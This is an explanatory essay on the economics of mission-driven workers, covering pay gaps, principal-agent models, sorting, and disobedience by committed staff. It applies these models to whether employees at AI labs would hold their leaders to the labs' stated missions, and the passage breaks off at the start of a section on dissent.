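# The economics of mission-driven workers, and what it predicts about staff at AI labs

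## The question and the basic concepts

Many people who work for charities, public agencies and other organizations with a social purpose could earn more elsewhere. Few of them get large bonuses for results, and often nobody can measure their work closely, yet many work hard. Economists explain this by supposing that such workers value the success of the work as well as the money. Economists call these workers motivated agents, and since the 1980s have built and tested models of how employers can best hire, pay and direct them. The models are also relevant to the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence, because several of them profess a public mission and recruit people who believe in it.

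Weisbrod (1980), in *Wage Differentials Between the Private For-Profit and Non-Profit Sectors*, found that American lawyers in nonprofit "public interest" firms earned $21,077 on average in 1973, while people with similar experience and credentials could expect $30,766 in private practice. Most of the public interest lawyers knew they were worse off, and 97% of those who said so thought it was worth it. But Hirsch found that American nonprofit and for-profit wages differ little, on average, for similar workers in similar jobs. Research cited in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) found that for-profit hospitals rely more heavily than nonprofit ones on performance bonuses for their managers.

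### The standard account of employment

Hard work on a flat wage is puzzling only if we assume the usual economic account of a job, the principal-agent model. The principal, here the employer, sets the terms of the work, and the agent does it. In the simple version in Ghatak's lecture *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents* (2026), the agent's effort, e, is the probability that a project succeeds. Effort costs the agent the equivalent of (c/2)e² in money, so each extra bit of effort is more tiresome than the last. The employer can see the result but not the effort, so it can tie pay only to the result. It offers a fixed wage, plus a bonus b if the project succeeds. The agent weighs the expected bonus, e × b, against the cost of effort and chooses e = b/c, which is zero if there is no bonus.

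Suppose success is worth $200,000 to a firm, and c is $400,000. Giving the project a 25% chance of success then takes effort that is as bad for the worker as losing $12,500, and a 50% chance takes effort as bad as losing $50,000. A 50% chance is best for the two combined, because any further effort would burden the worker by more than it adds to the project's expected value. The firm could induce that effort by promising the worker the whole $200,000 for success and charging a fee for the job. But the worker would owe the fee even if the project failed, and most workers could not pay it. Economists call this constraint limited liability, meaning that pay cannot fall below some floor.

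With the floor at $20,000, every dollar of bonus now comes out of the firm's share. If the bonus is b, the firm's expected profit is (b/400,000) × (200,000 − b) − 20,000, which is largest when b is $100,000. At that bonus, the worker puts in enough effort for a 25% chance of success, half the ideal. The firm's expected profit is then $5,000, and the worker can expect $32,500 after subtracting the cost of effort.

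The last ingredient is the outside option, meaning what the worker would get by taking the best alternative to the job. If that is $30,000, it changes nothing. If it is $38,000, the worker will turn the job down until the firm raises the bonus to $120,000. The chance of success goes up to 30% and the firm's expected profit falls to $4,000. (The firm does better to raise the bonus than the fixed wage, because the bonus buys effort too.)

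On this account, an employer who offers weak bonuses, or "low-powered" incentives, should get weak effort. But the account leaves out any stake the worker has in the result. Besley and Ghatak define a mission as the features of a project that make some people value its success beyond the money they receive. A worker's motivation, written θ, is the size of that extra value, measured in the same units as pay. It acts like a bonus that the employer does not have to fund.

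### Compensating differentials and sorting

Motivation also affects what an employer must pay to fill the job. Since Adam Smith, economists have argued that pay offsets a job's good and bad features. If two jobs call for the same skill and one is dangerous, the dangerous one has to pay more or nobody will take it. A pleasant job can pay less, and a mission can be one of the features that make a job pleasant. Economists call the difference in pay a compensating differential.

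Weisbrod considered two explanations for the lawyers' pay gap. Perhaps all lawyers have the same tastes, and any of them would give up roughly $9,700 a year for interesting cases and a good cause. Or perhaps tastes differ, and the lawyers who cared most about the cause chose public-interest work. He found support for the second explanation. Of the public-interest lawyers, 93% described themselves as liberal or further left, against 51% in private firms. He also estimated that lawyers in each sector would have earned more in the other, which is hard to explain unless they preferred to be where they were. He conceded that unmeasured differences in productivity or working conditions could explain some of this.

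If sorting occurs, the staff of a mission-driven organization are unusual, and a bonus or an order that works in an ordinary firm may not work on them. In a later book, Weisbrod wrote that managers would "sort themselves", each moving to the type of organization most compatible with his or her preferences. He also thought that people's behavior changes with the people around them, so some of the commitment that an organization appears to recruit may develop after people join.

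### Why mission-driven organizations might differ

*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) calls "contract failure" the leading economic theory of nonprofits. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed the theory in 1980, and it has little to do with staff. Suppose a nursing home charges $100 a day, good care costs $100 to provide and poor care costs $80, and families cannot tell which their relative is getting. An owner who provides poor care makes $20 a day. A nonprofit may earn a surplus but cannot legally distribute it to the people who control the organization, so its manager has less reason to cheat and families have more reason to trust it.

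Ghatak points out that the rule is not fully effective, because managers can take the surplus as salary and perks, and because nonprofits that compete with ordinary firms may come to behave like them. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), a critique in the *American Business Law Journal*, disputes that nonprofits are generally more trustworthy, and argues that comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating is the wrong test. Even where the rule works, it is an external restraint on leaders and doesn't depend on what anyone in the organization believes. Staff may still care about the rule. Besley and Ghatak note that an employer free to divert the mission later will find it harder to recruit people who are drawn by the mission, if they expect the diversion.

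The political scientist James Q. Wilson focused on staff in *Bureaucracy* (1989), which describes government agencies as cultures with their own sense of what the job is. In a review of the book, the blogger davekasten retells Wilson's account of the US Social Security Administration, whose employees welcomed longer opening hours, including nights and weekends, because these helped them serve pensioners. Then the agency had to start deciding who was disabled enough to qualify for benefits. This was slow, adversarial work, and staff hated it. Deadlines slipped and morale collapsed. Agencies did not always welcome growth, either. The Agriculture Department tried to give away the food stamp program, which made up two-thirds of its budget.

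*Principled Agents* (2013), an essay in The American Interest, presents a similar idea about organizations where nobody can measure each person's output. Workers who have absorbed strong norms in effect monitor themselves, so they stay late and turn down better-paid offers even when no one is checking. Wilson observed that staff with a strong mission neglect whatever lies outside it, such as diplomats who take little interest in the security of their embassies. He also noted that leaders whose staff resist change can hire a new professional group whose values already suit it.

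Tirole (1994), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, arrived at the idea of missions through a different argument. Government agencies have many goals, some of which nobody can measure, and a strong bonus for the measurable ones would damage the rest. A tax collector paid for each dollar collected would harass taxpayers. Formal incentives therefore have to stay weak, and officials work largely to build a reputation that will help them get their next job or promotion.

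Tirole's 1993 working paper includes a small model of how a mission can arise from officials' concern for their future pay. Performance on a task is talent multiplied by effort. If future employers assume that an official is ignoring the task, they learn nothing about talent from the result, so it doesn't affect later pay and the official may as well ignore the task. If they assume that the official is trying, a good result raises their opinion of the official's talent, so effort is rewarded with higher pay later. Either assumption is therefore self-fulfilling. When effort e has a cost of e²/2, average talent is m, and future pay has weight δ, the official who is expected to try chooses effort equal to the square root of δm. With several tasks, the "mission" is the one future employers expect officials to work on, which need not be the one that serves the public best. A forceful leader can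 influence which task becomes the mission, and Tirole cites Gifford Pinchot at the Bureau of Forestry and J. Edgar Hoover at the FBI. A follow-up paper, *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1998), found that multiple missions weaken incentives, especially when outsiders are unsure which mission the agency is pursuing.

In Tirole's model, people can work hard toward a mission without caring about it, because they expect the work to look good on a résumé. Their behavior is hard to tell apart from that of the workers in Weisbrod's and Wilson's accounts, who believe in the mission. The two kinds of worker should behave differently when the mission changes. Careerists will work toward whatever impresses the people they want to impress, but it is less clear what believers will do.

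### The question about AI labs

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops AI models that are among the most capable in existence. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic says its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Both companies also sell products and answer to investors.

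In the economists' sense, employees are motivated if they would give something up to see the mission succeed. Lab employees can be motivated in this sense even though they are hardly underpaid in the way the public-interest lawyers were. Suppose many of them are, and their leaders at some point want to do something the mission seemed to forbid. Do such staff hold the leaders to the mission, or are they easier to lead away from it than people who came for the money?

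Discipline here means that staff make leaders worse off for departing from the mission, whether by withholding effort, refusing tasks, speaking out or leaving. Steerability is how easily leaders can get staff to go along with decisions that the mission, as staff understood it when they joined, would have ruled out. Both show in behavior, so an outsider can look for them without guessing whether anyone is sincere. When a lab drops a public commitment, the outsider can ask how many people resigned or protested, whether the work slowed, whether the company had to raise pay to keep people, and whether it backed down. Even a loud protest is weak discipline if it does the leaders no harm. If staff carry on as before at the same pay and repeat the new justification, that looks like steerability.

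When leaders damage a lab's mission, the more committed employees may stay longer than the less committed ones. Suppose a lab pays two employees $300,000 each, and both could earn $340,000 in a job with no mission. One values the mission at $100,000 a year and the other at $40,000. The leaders then make a decision that destroys a quarter of the mission's value to each of them. The job is now worth $330,000 to the less committed employee, who leaves. It is still worth $375,000 to the more committed one, who would not quit until the leaders had destroyed more than 60% of the mission's value to that employee.

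So commitment can let leaders depart from the mission without losing the committed employee. It also gives that employee more to be angry about, having lost $25,000 of value while the other lost only $10,000. The committed employee may work less or fight the decision from inside, which hurts the leaders even though nobody has resigned. The example depends on the lab paying both people the same. If it had cut the believer's pay to the lowest figure that person would accept, the believer would also be no better off staying than leaving, and would quit at the first departure from the mission.

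Persuasion complicates this further, because the loss in the example occurs only if the employee agrees that the decision hurts the mission. The labs' missions specify an outcome but not how to reach it, so a leader can argue that releasing a powerful model early serves humanity, or that holding it back does. Unlike an employee who cares only about money, one who cares about the outcome has a particular reason to listen to such arguments, and may well defer to leaders who seem to know more about how to reach it. Sometimes the leaders will be right, so going along with a change is not in itself a failure of judgment.

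Staff silence is the hardest evidence to interpret because it can have several causes. Leaders may have persuaded staff, staff may sincerely think the decision is a good one, or leaders may have expected a revolt and never tried anything worse. In the last case, the threat of revolt has restrained leaders but left almost no evidence that it did. The most useful cases are those in which a lab departed from a written commitment, because then it is at least clear that the lab changed course.

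## 2005: a model of workers matched to a mission

In 2005, Besley and Ghatak added the worker's stake in the result to the standard account of a job. Their model gives formulas for how much a motivated worker earns, how hard they work and which employer they end up with. It also gives a first answer to the question about leaders and staff. Even if nobody protests or resigns, an employer in the model may drop a change that would have been worthwhile with ordinary workers, because its own staff would care less about the new project and put less effort into it.

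### How motivation replaces a bonus

An employer needs one worker to carry out a project. The worker's effort, e, is again the chance of success, and it now costs the worker e²/2. All money amounts are in units of the constant c from the earlier example, so if c is $400,000, 0.6 means $240,000. Success is worth π to the employer, and some of π may be satisfaction rather than money, because employers can care about missions too. The worker receives a fixed wage whatever happens. If the project succeeds, the worker also gets a bonus, b, and the non-monetary gain, θ.

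The worker is now working for b + θ instead of b alone, and so chooses

e = b + θ.

As before, the employer keeps the fixed wage at the pay floor, w. Its expected payoff is therefore (π − b)(b + θ) − w. A bigger bonus makes success more likely but leaves the employer with less of it, and the best balance is

b = (π − θ)/2.

Effort is then (π + θ)/2, and the employer's payoff is (π + θ)²/4 − w. A worker with 0.1 more motivation gets a bonus 0.05 smaller but puts in 0.05 more effort.

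Suppose π is 0.6 and the pay floor is zero. The employer could hire one of three types of worker. A matched worker shares its mission, a mismatched worker prefers a different mission but sees some value in this one, and an unmotivated worker cares only about money.

| Worker | Motivation θ | Bonus b | Effort e | Expected pay (b × e) | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.0675 | 0.2025 |
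| Mismatched | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.0875 | 0.1225 |
| Unmotivated | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The matched worker puts in the most effort and earns the least. But motivation does not remove the underlying problem, which is that the employer cannot see effort and so cannot write it into the contract. If it could, the two would agree on an effort level of 0.9, twice what the matched worker gives.

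Across these three workers, bonuses are lowest where effort is highest, even though a bigger bonus would make any one of them try harder. Besley and Ghatak (2014), in *Solving Agency Problems*, concluded that heavy use of bonuses can be a symptom of weak motivation.

If the worker cares about success more than the employer does, the formula gives a negative bonus, which would be a fine for succeeding. The employer does better to pay no bonus. With π at 0.3 and θ at 0.4, the worker gives effort of 0.4 for the fixed wage alone, and the employer's payoff is 0.12.

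All this assumes that the worker has no better offer. At the best level of effort, the job is worth (b + θ)²/2 + w to the worker. If that is less than the outside option, u, the employer has to raise the bonus until the two are equal:

b = √(2(u − w)) − θ.

Effort is then √(2(u − w)), which no longer depends on motivation. When u is 0.125, all three workers give effort of 0.5. The matched worker gets a bonus of 0.2, the mismatched one 0.4 and the unmotivated one 0.5. The employer's payoffs are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, respectively. The employer still gains from a worker's motivation, because the bonus is lower by the full θ. In Ghatak's lecture, the bonus "simply taxes away" what the worker gets from the mission.

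A motivated worker would therefore like to look unmotivated. If the outside option is low and a matched worker can pass for someone who only wants money, the bonus rises from 0.15 to 0.3, and the value of the job to that worker rises from about 0.10 to 0.18. The 2005 model rules this out by assuming that employers can see exactly how motivated each worker is. In a later talk, *Pro-social Motivation & Incentives*, Ghatak described the lower bonus as a penalty on motivated workers that creates a selection problem, and argued that the problem is worse where other jobs are scarce.

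### Whether committed staff need less monitoring

In the 2005 model, the employer cannot see anyone's effort and cannot pay to see it. Because the model contains no decision about supervision, it does not support the common claim that mission-driven staff need less of it.

The better support comes from a model of badly measured results in Besley and Ghatak (2018), in *Prosocial motivation and incentives*, which Ghatak sets out in the lecture. The employer no longer knows for certain whether the project succeeded. It sees a signal that is right with probability q, and it pays the bonus when the signal is good. Sometimes the worker succeeds and gets nothing, and sometimes the worker fails and collects the bonus anyway. Extra effort therefore does less to raise the chance of a bonus, and the worker chooses

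e = b(2q − 1) + θ.

When q is one half, the signal is no better than a coin toss, so effort depends only on motivation and not on any bonus.

Suppose the signal is right 80% of the time, with π still at 0.6. An unmotivated worker's best bonus is about 0.22, which buys effort of only 0.13, and the employer's payoff falls from 0.09 to about 0.018. With the matched worker, the employer does best to drop the bonus entirely. Effort falls to 0.3, but the employer's payoff only falls from 0.2025 to 0.18. (Ghatak's slides state that the best bonus shrinks as measurement improves, which is not true in general. For this matched worker it is zero until q reaches about 0.81, and then rises to 0.15.)

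On these figures, going from an 80% signal to a perfect one is worth 0.072 to the employer of an unmotivated worker and 0.0225 to the employer of a matched one. If supervision works by making the signal more accurate, an employer with committed staff should be willing to pay less than a third as much for it. So the idea that such staff need less monitoring is reasonable, but it depends on the worker and the employer meaning the same thing by success. If they don't, a committed worker whom nobody is watching may work hard on something the employer does not want.

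Weak bonuses can also protect work that nobody measures. In another model in the lecture, the worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't, and cares equally about both. If effort on one task does not make the other more tiring, unmeasured effort equals θ whatever the bonus. But effort on one task usually leaves less energy for the other. Suppose the cost of effort on each task is as before, and doing both adds a cost of half the product of the two efforts. With θ at 0.3 and no bonus, the worker gives 0.2 to each task. A bonus of 0.15 on the measured task raises effort there to 0.4 and lowers effort on the other to 0.1. With a bonus of 0.3, the worker gives 0.6 to the measured task and nothing to the other.

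Besley and Ghatak cite the well-known case of Chicago public school teachers who cheated to help their students on standardized tests when the teachers' pay depended on the scores. Removing the bonus solves this only if the worker has some other motivation, because an unmotivated worker without a bonus does neither task.

A laboratory experiment by Jones, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2018) only partly supports the model. In jobs without a mission, performance pay raised effort on the rewarded task and lowered it on the unrewarded one, as the model predicts. In jobs with a mission, it had little effect on either task. This second result fits poorly with the formula e = b + θ, in which a given bonus adds the same amount of effort however motivated the worker is.

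### Who ends up working for whom

So far we have assumed that the employer already has a worker. To see who would hire whom, Besley and Ghatak imagine two kinds of mission-oriented employer, equally good but with different missions, and two kinds of motivated worker, one who prefers each mission. There are also commercial employers, and workers who care only about money. The two missions could be religious and secular schooling. A teacher who prefers religious schooling has a θ of 0.3 at a religious school, 0.1 at a secular one and zero at a commercial firm.

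A matching is stable if no employer and worker who are not already matched with each other could both do better by pairing up. Suppose the religious school employs the secular teacher and the secular school employs the religious one. Each school's payoff is 0.1225, and each teacher's is about 0.06. If the teachers trade places, the payoffs rise to 0.2025 for each school and about 0.10 for each teacher, so the original matching was not stable.

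The mismatch is unstable even if the teachers demand different pay. The religious school would keep the secular teacher only if the religious teacher demanded a better deal, and the secular school would keep the religious teacher only if the reverse were true, so at least one school would want to switch. Much the same argument rules out motivated teachers working in commercial firms while schools employ unmotivated ones, because a commercial firm gains nothing from a worker's interest in schooling and the right school can outbid it. In every stable matching, then, workers join employers who share their mission.

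For this result, Besley and Ghatak assume that job searches take no time or money, that everyone can see what everyone else cares about, and that each mission has equal numbers of employers and workers. They present the result as a benchmark for what sorting could achieve, and they expect real labor markets to fall short of it.

The results also depend on whether workers disagree about missions or differ in quality. *Sorting with Motivated Agents*, a follow-up paper by Besley and Ghatak (2006), assumes that everyone agrees which teachers and schools are better. Good teachers are scarce and prefer good schools, so worse schools have to offer bonuses to attract them, while the best schools may not need to. Sorting still raises average productivity, but it widens the gap between schools, and bad schools with bad teachers gain nothing.

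### What richer employers do to the bargain

In the 2005 model, workers' outside options come from the commercial sector. If commercial employers outnumber the workers who care only about money, the employers bid against each other until their profits disappear. When success is worth 0.5 to a commercial firm and the pay floor is zero, the bonus there rises to 0.5 and the job is worth 0.125 to a worker. The earlier example used this outside option, and the matched worker's bonus was 0.2. That is 0.3 less than the commercial bonus, a difference equal to the worker's motivation.

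When success is worth less than 0.45 to commercial firms, they have no effect on the matched worker, who already does better at the mission-oriented employer. Above that level, whenever commercial firms raise their bonuses, the mission-oriented employer must raise its own by the same amount. Its payoff falls to 0.18 if success is worth 0.6 to commercial firms, and to 0.08 if it is worth 0.8. Because the worker is motivated by the mission, the employer can keep the worker until success is worth 0.9 to commercial firms, one and a half times what it is worth to the employer.

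If there are too few commercial jobs instead, the alternative to working for the mission is unemployment. The matched worker's bonus goes back to 0.15, and commercial firms' earnings no longer affect it.

Besley and Ghatak use the two cases to explain why bonuses became popular in the British public sector when they did. In their account, Margaret Thatcher's efforts to change public agencies' missions reduced motivation in the 1980s, but unemployment was high and pay schemes changed little. When full employment returned in the 1990s and private wages rose, public employers began to imitate private incentives. They also mention American nonprofit hospitals, which tied top managers' pay more closely to financial results as managed care made the market more competitive. These interpretations were made after the event, and other explanations are possible.

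The staff of AI labs generally have well-paid alternatives, so the case with strong competition for workers probably fits them better. If so, high pay at a lab may only mean that other employers pay well, and a better measure of motivation is how much more the same people could earn elsewhere. Motivated staff may also work no harder than unmotivated staff would, and the lab would benefit from their commitment mainly through a lower wage bill.

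### Compromising on the mission

An employer that can't find a perfect match can also move its mission toward the worker's. Besley and Ghatak represent a school's curriculum as a point on a line from 0, fully secular, to 1, highly religious. The school and the teacher each have an ideal point, and they value success less the further the curriculum is from their own ideal. The loss is half the square of the distance, so it is small near the ideal point and grows quickly further away.

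Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the school under its ideal curriculum and 0.3 to the teacher under the teacher's ideal, and the two ideals are about 0.63 apart. If the school insists on its own curriculum, success is worth 0.1 to the teacher and the school's payoff is 0.1225, as with the mismatched worker above. At the midpoint, success is worth 0.05 less to each side than at its own ideal, or 0.55 to the school and 0.25 to the teacher. Effort rises from 0.35 to 0.4, the bonus falls from 0.25 to 0.15, and the school's payoff rises to 0.16.

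The midpoint is best because the school's payoff depends on the sum of the two values. As the school starts to move away from its ideal, it loses almost nothing and the teacher gains a good deal, but past the midpoint each further step would lose the school more than the teacher gains. Even with the best compromise, the school's payoff is lower than the 0.2025 it would get with a teacher who shares its mission.

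The same numbers illustrate Besley and Ghatak's case for letting schools choose their own curriculum. If the government imposes the midpoint on every school, even a well-matched school and teacher have values of only 0.55 and 0.25, and effort is 0.4. If schools are free to differ, effort rises to 0.45 everywhere with no increase in bonuses. Besley and Ghatak concede that this may be too optimistic. Sorting people by their beliefs may divide them, and some missions are ideological and do society no good, but a good match raises effort on those missions too.

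Compromise also requires a promise the school can't break. Besley and Ghatak assume that if the contract can't specify the curriculum and the school chooses it after hiring, the school will choose its own ideal, as the teacher can foresee.

### When staff make a change unprofitable

An employer that already has a matched worker faces a similar calculation when it considers changing the project. Suppose a new version would raise the value of success to the employer from 0.6 to 0.7 but lower the worker's motivation from 0.3 to 0.1. The employer doubles the bonus from 0.15 to 0.3 to compensate, but effort still falls from 0.45 to 0.4. The employer's payoff drops from 0.2025 to 0.16, so it does better to keep the original project.

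With an unmotivated worker, the same change would have gone ahead, because it would have raised the employer's payoff from 0.09 to 0.1225. The employer of a motivated worker has to consider π + θ, and the change adds 0.1 to π but takes 0.2 from θ. Besley and Ghatak offer this as a reason why public agencies often seem conservative. Reformers tend to judge a change by its financial benefits, which are part of π, and overlook its effect on the staff's interest in the work. Besley and Ghatak suggest that the argument could apply equally to religious organizations and advocacy groups.

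The leaders drop the plan because they see that enthusiasm would fall. This is a form of discipline, although the worker makes no threat and may not intend to influence the employer. The prospect of lower enthusiasm can block a good reform that the staff dislike as well as a betrayal of the mission.

If the worker has a strong outside option, the employer bears the cost of the change through higher pay. With u at 0.125, the employer must raise the matched worker's bonus from 0.2 to 0.4 after the change to prevent a resignation. Effort stays at 0.5, and the employer's payoff falls from 0.2 to 0.15. At a lab whose staff can easily leave, higher pay after a controversial decision may therefore be a sign of discipline on the employer, even if work continues at the same speed.

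The same check applies to outside donors. Suppose a donor wants the employer to adopt a mission that the employer likes as much as the current one but the worker values at only 0.1. The employer's payoff would fall by 0.08, so the donor would have to offer at least that much. Besley and Ghatak conjecture that organizations funded by an endowment will generally be more productive than those whose funders can influence the mission. They note that when President George W. Bush announced federal support for faith-based programs in 2001, some conservatives worried that government involvement would undermine the churches' independence.

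But the employer will override the staff's objections if the gain is large enough. If the new project raised π to 0.85 instead of 0.7, the employer's payoff would be about 0.226 even if the worker's motivation fell to 0.1, and the change would go ahead. Staff can deter a departure from the mission only when they lose more from it than the leaders gain. When a company has billions of dollars at stake in a decision, staff could need a great deal of motivation to deter it.

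Besley and Ghatak illustrate the result with a worker who cares about success less than the employer does. The check is weaker when the worker cares more. Suppose success is worth 0.2 to the employer and 0.6 to the worker, whose outside option is low. The employer pays no bonus, and its payoff is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. Now suppose a change would raise the value of success to 0.3 for the employer and cut it to 0.45 for the worker. The combined value would fall by 0.05, but the employer would still make the change because its own payoff would rise to 0.135.

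The employer in this example was getting plenty of effort without paying extra for it, and still gets most of that effort. Its payoff, the product of the two values, has risen because its own value is up by half while the worker's is down by only a quarter. The job's value to the worker has fallen from 0.18 to about 0.10, but the employer doesn't bear that loss. So if staff are far more committed than their leaders, that commitment lets the leaders take away more of the mission before the leaders are worse off themselves.

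### What the check depends on

The employer might also replace the worker. In the example where π rises to 0.7, the change becomes profitable once the employer can find someone who values the new project at more than 0.2. Besley and Ghatak expect such replacements to happen over time in public agencies. When an election brings in leaders with a different mission, morale and productivity fall, then recover as people who prefer the new mission take the jobs. They suggest there may be a case for changing agency staff when the government changes. Existing staff therefore constrain the employer most in the short run, and for longer where suitable replacements are hard to find.

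Staff also have to know what the leaders are doing. In the model they do, because everyone can see what kind of employer they work for. Suppose instead that the matched worker has already put in effort of 0.45, believing the project is the old one, and the employer then quietly switches to the version worth 0.7. The employer still pays the bonus of 0.15, and its payoff is 0.2475, which is more than it gets from staying with the mission and much more than the 0.16 from an open change. A departure from the mission that staff discover too late, or never, doesn't reduce the employer's payoff from that project. It may reduce the payoff from the next one, if staff have learned to expect it.

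Because of this temptation, an employer may gain by limiting its own future choices. Besley and Ghatak suggest a board of trustees to safeguard the mission, or a leader who is personally dedicated to it. Promoting insiders may also help. They add that formal nonprofit status matters only because leaders can't write a contract that fixes the mission in advance. These safeguards restrain leaders directly, so they could still work when staff can't see what is happening.

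Leaders may also be able to change the project without lowering θ. If they convince the matched worker that the new version serves the mission just as well, motivation stays at 0.3 while π rises to 0.7. The employer's payoff rises to 0.25, and effort rises from 0.45 to 0.5 because the employer now finds it worthwhile to pay a bigger bonus. The model allows this because it takes the worker's view of each mission as given and doesn't explain how people form such views. The result is the same whether or not the leaders are right. An outsider would see staff working harder on a project that the original mission might have ruled out.

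This gap is more serious for AI labs than for schools. A teacher who wants a religious curriculum can tell whether a school teaches one, but AI labs promise an outcome in their missions without specifying how to reach it.

The model is also limited because the employer has only one worker. In a large organization, some of the discipline on the employer would remain even if workers didn't coordinate. If everyone becomes less interested in the work, everyone does a little less of it, and the losses add up. But an employee who refuses an order or speaks out bears the consequences personally, while everyone who shares the mission benefits, so each employee has some reason to leave it to somebody else.

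But staff who manage to act together can threaten much more than a loss of enthusiasm. In the main example, an employer that goes ahead with the unpopular change loses 0.0425. If all its staff could credibly threaten to stop work, it could lose the whole 0.2025. The model leaves out the difficulty of organizing and the power of organized staff.

The model also assumes that workers are at worst indifferent to the employer's project. Someone who came to think that a lab's work was dangerous might want it to fail, which would make θ negative. If the change that raises π to 0.7 also took θ to −0.1, the employer's payoff would be 0.09, so the check would be stronger. The model also assumes that a worker who quits stops getting anything from the mission, but in a 2001 model of public goods that Ghatak describes in the lecture, a partner who walks away from a project still cares how it turns out.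 An employee like that might stay at a lab to influence it, even when the pay and the work no longer justify staying.

In the 2005 model, the worker can influence the employer only through effort and the decision to take the job. The worker cannot argue that the employer has chosen the wrong project, or refuse one project while continuing to work on another. Other economists were starting to model such open disagreement at about the same time.

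## 2005 to 2009: models in which committed staff resist orders

Workers can share a leader's mission and still disagree about how to pursue it. *Too Motivated?* (Van den Steen, 2005) showed that when they disagree, the workers who care most about success are the most likely to disobey. Other economists found that disagreement can improve decisions even when nobody disobeys, because a leader who needs the staff's effort must consider which projects they will work hard on. In these models, committed staff can restrain a leader only if they do not want exactly what the leader wants.

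### Why the keenest worker disobeys

In Van den Steen's model, the worker and employer have differing priors, so they openly disagree about what will work even though they have the same information. Neither treats the other's opinion as a reason to revise their own.

Suppose the employer orders project A. The employer thinks A has a 70% chance of success and an alternative, B, only 40%, while the worker thinks the reverse. The worker could do B anyway, but would face a penalty, such as a lost promotion, that is as bad as losing 0.12. The worker thinks switching to B adds 30 percentage points to the chance of success, so switching is worth 0.3 × (b + θ), where b is again the bonus and θ the worker's motivation. The unmotivated worker in Besley and Ghatak's model has a bonus of 0.3 and no motivation, so switching is worth 0.09, less than the penalty, and the worker obeys. The matched worker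 has a bonus of only 0.15 but a motivation of 0.3, so switching is worth 0.135, more than the penalty, and the worker disobeys. The matched worker disobeys because success matters more to them, but the employer thinks the switch has cut the chance of success from 70% to 40%.

A bigger bonus would make this worse. In the standard account, a bonus gives the worker a reason to do what the employer wants. That would work here if the worker agreed that A was more likely to succeed but found B more fun. If the extra fun were worth 0.12, any bonus above 0.4 would get the worker to choose A. But when the worker and the employer disagree about what will succeed, a bonus above 0.4 gives even the unmotivated worker enough at stake to disobey. To keep the matched worker obedient, the employer can't offer a bonus of more than 0.1. Van den Steen concluded that workers who have to take orders will have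 pay that depends only weakly on results. This is another possible reason for weak bonuses in mission-driven organizations.

Cutting the bonus prevents disobedience only up to a point, because a worker whose motivation is above 0.4 will disobey even with no bonus. Van den Steen therefore expected firms with such workers to coordinate them in ways other than giving orders. He also found that more motivation can leave everyone, including the worker, worse off, so a firm may do better to look for people who care less. A firm may also prefer to base pay on a manager's judgment even when it can measure results perfectly, presumably because a manager can reward people for following the plan.

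Firms can let workers choose their own projects instead of giving them orders. People work harder on plans they believe in, and *The Limits of Authority* (Van den Steen, 2007) found that firms will delegate more decisions when they need that effort. But if workers disagree and each follows their own plan, their work may not fit together. Hiring people who already think alike eases this conflict between motivation and coordination, though Van den Steen considered it a costly solution.

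The more an AI lab's employees care about its mission, the harder it will be to make them work on a plan they think won't serve it. This resistance, like the loss of enthusiasm in Besley and Ghatak's model, can block a good plan as well as one that departs from the mission.

### A leader who needs the staff's effort

Staff who dislike an order can put in less effort rather than defy it, as in Besley and Ghatak's model, and a leader who expects this may reconsider the order. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009) studied this kind of passive resistance in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* and found that it can improve an organization's decisions. Their 2005 working paper gives the full derivation.

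A leader chooses between two projects, and an implementer carries out her choice. Only one project can succeed, and only if the implementer puts in effort. Each project is equally likely to be the right one. The leader has private evidence that points to the right project with probability α. She and the implementer both gain from a success, and each gains more if the successful project is their own favorite. When she gives the order, she doesn't know which project he prefers. She knows only the probability that they have the same favorite, called the congruence, β.

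Suppose success is worth 1 to the leader on her favorite project and 0.6 on the other. For the implementer, the values are 1 and 0.5. His effort has a cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and he learns it after he gets the order. He puts in effort if his expected benefit is greater than the cost, so the probability that he does equals that benefit. If the evidence is right 60% of the time and he trusts her to follow it, he puts in effort with probability 0.6 when the order is for his favorite project and 0.3 when it isn't.

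Now suppose the evidence favors the project the leader likes less. If congruence is 0.9, the implementer probably likes it less too, and the chance that he puts in effort is only 33%. The project then succeeds about 20% of the time and is worth 0.12 to the leader. Her favorite has only a 40% chance of being the right project, but the chance of effort is 57%. It succeeds about 23% of the time and is worth 0.23 to her, so she ignores the evidence. If congruence is 0.3, the project the evidence favors is worth 0.18 to her and her favorite only 0.16, so she follows the evidence.

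Writing H for the chance of effort on an order the implementer likes, and L for the chance on one he dislikes, the leader follows unwelcome evidence if

α × [βL + (1 − β)H] × 0.6 ≥ (1 − α) × [βH + (1 − β)L] × 1.

Each side multiplies the chance that a project is the right one by the chance of effort and by what success is worth to the leader. The left side is for the project that the evidence favors, and the right side is for her own favorite. In this example H is α and L is half of α, and the condition becomes

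β ≤ (2.2α − 1) / (1 − 0.4α).

With evidence that is right 60% of the time, the limit on congruence is about 0.42. Between that limit and about 0.56, the leader follows unwelcome evidence only some of the time, and above that range she always orders her favorite project. With evidence that is right 80% of the time, the formula gives a limit of 1.12. Congruence is a probability and can't exceed 1, so she always follows the evidence. Even if she is certain that the implementer shares her taste, the project that the evidence supports is worth 0.19 to her and her favorite only 0.16, because her favorite will probably fail however hard he works.

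Staff who wanted the project to succeed but had no favorite would work equally hard on either project. The leader would then have only her own bias to overcome, and she would follow evidence that was right more than 62.5% of the time. If the evidence is right 60% of the time, she ignores unwelcome findings unless the staff lean against her. If it is right 70% of the time, she would follow it if her staff had no favorite, but not if they all shared hers, because their enthusiasm makes her favorite worth ordering even when the evidence is against it. Staff who care which project they work on can therefore make a leader more or less responsive to evidence than staff with no favorite would, depending on whether they share her preferences.

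### Why dissent makes orders more credible

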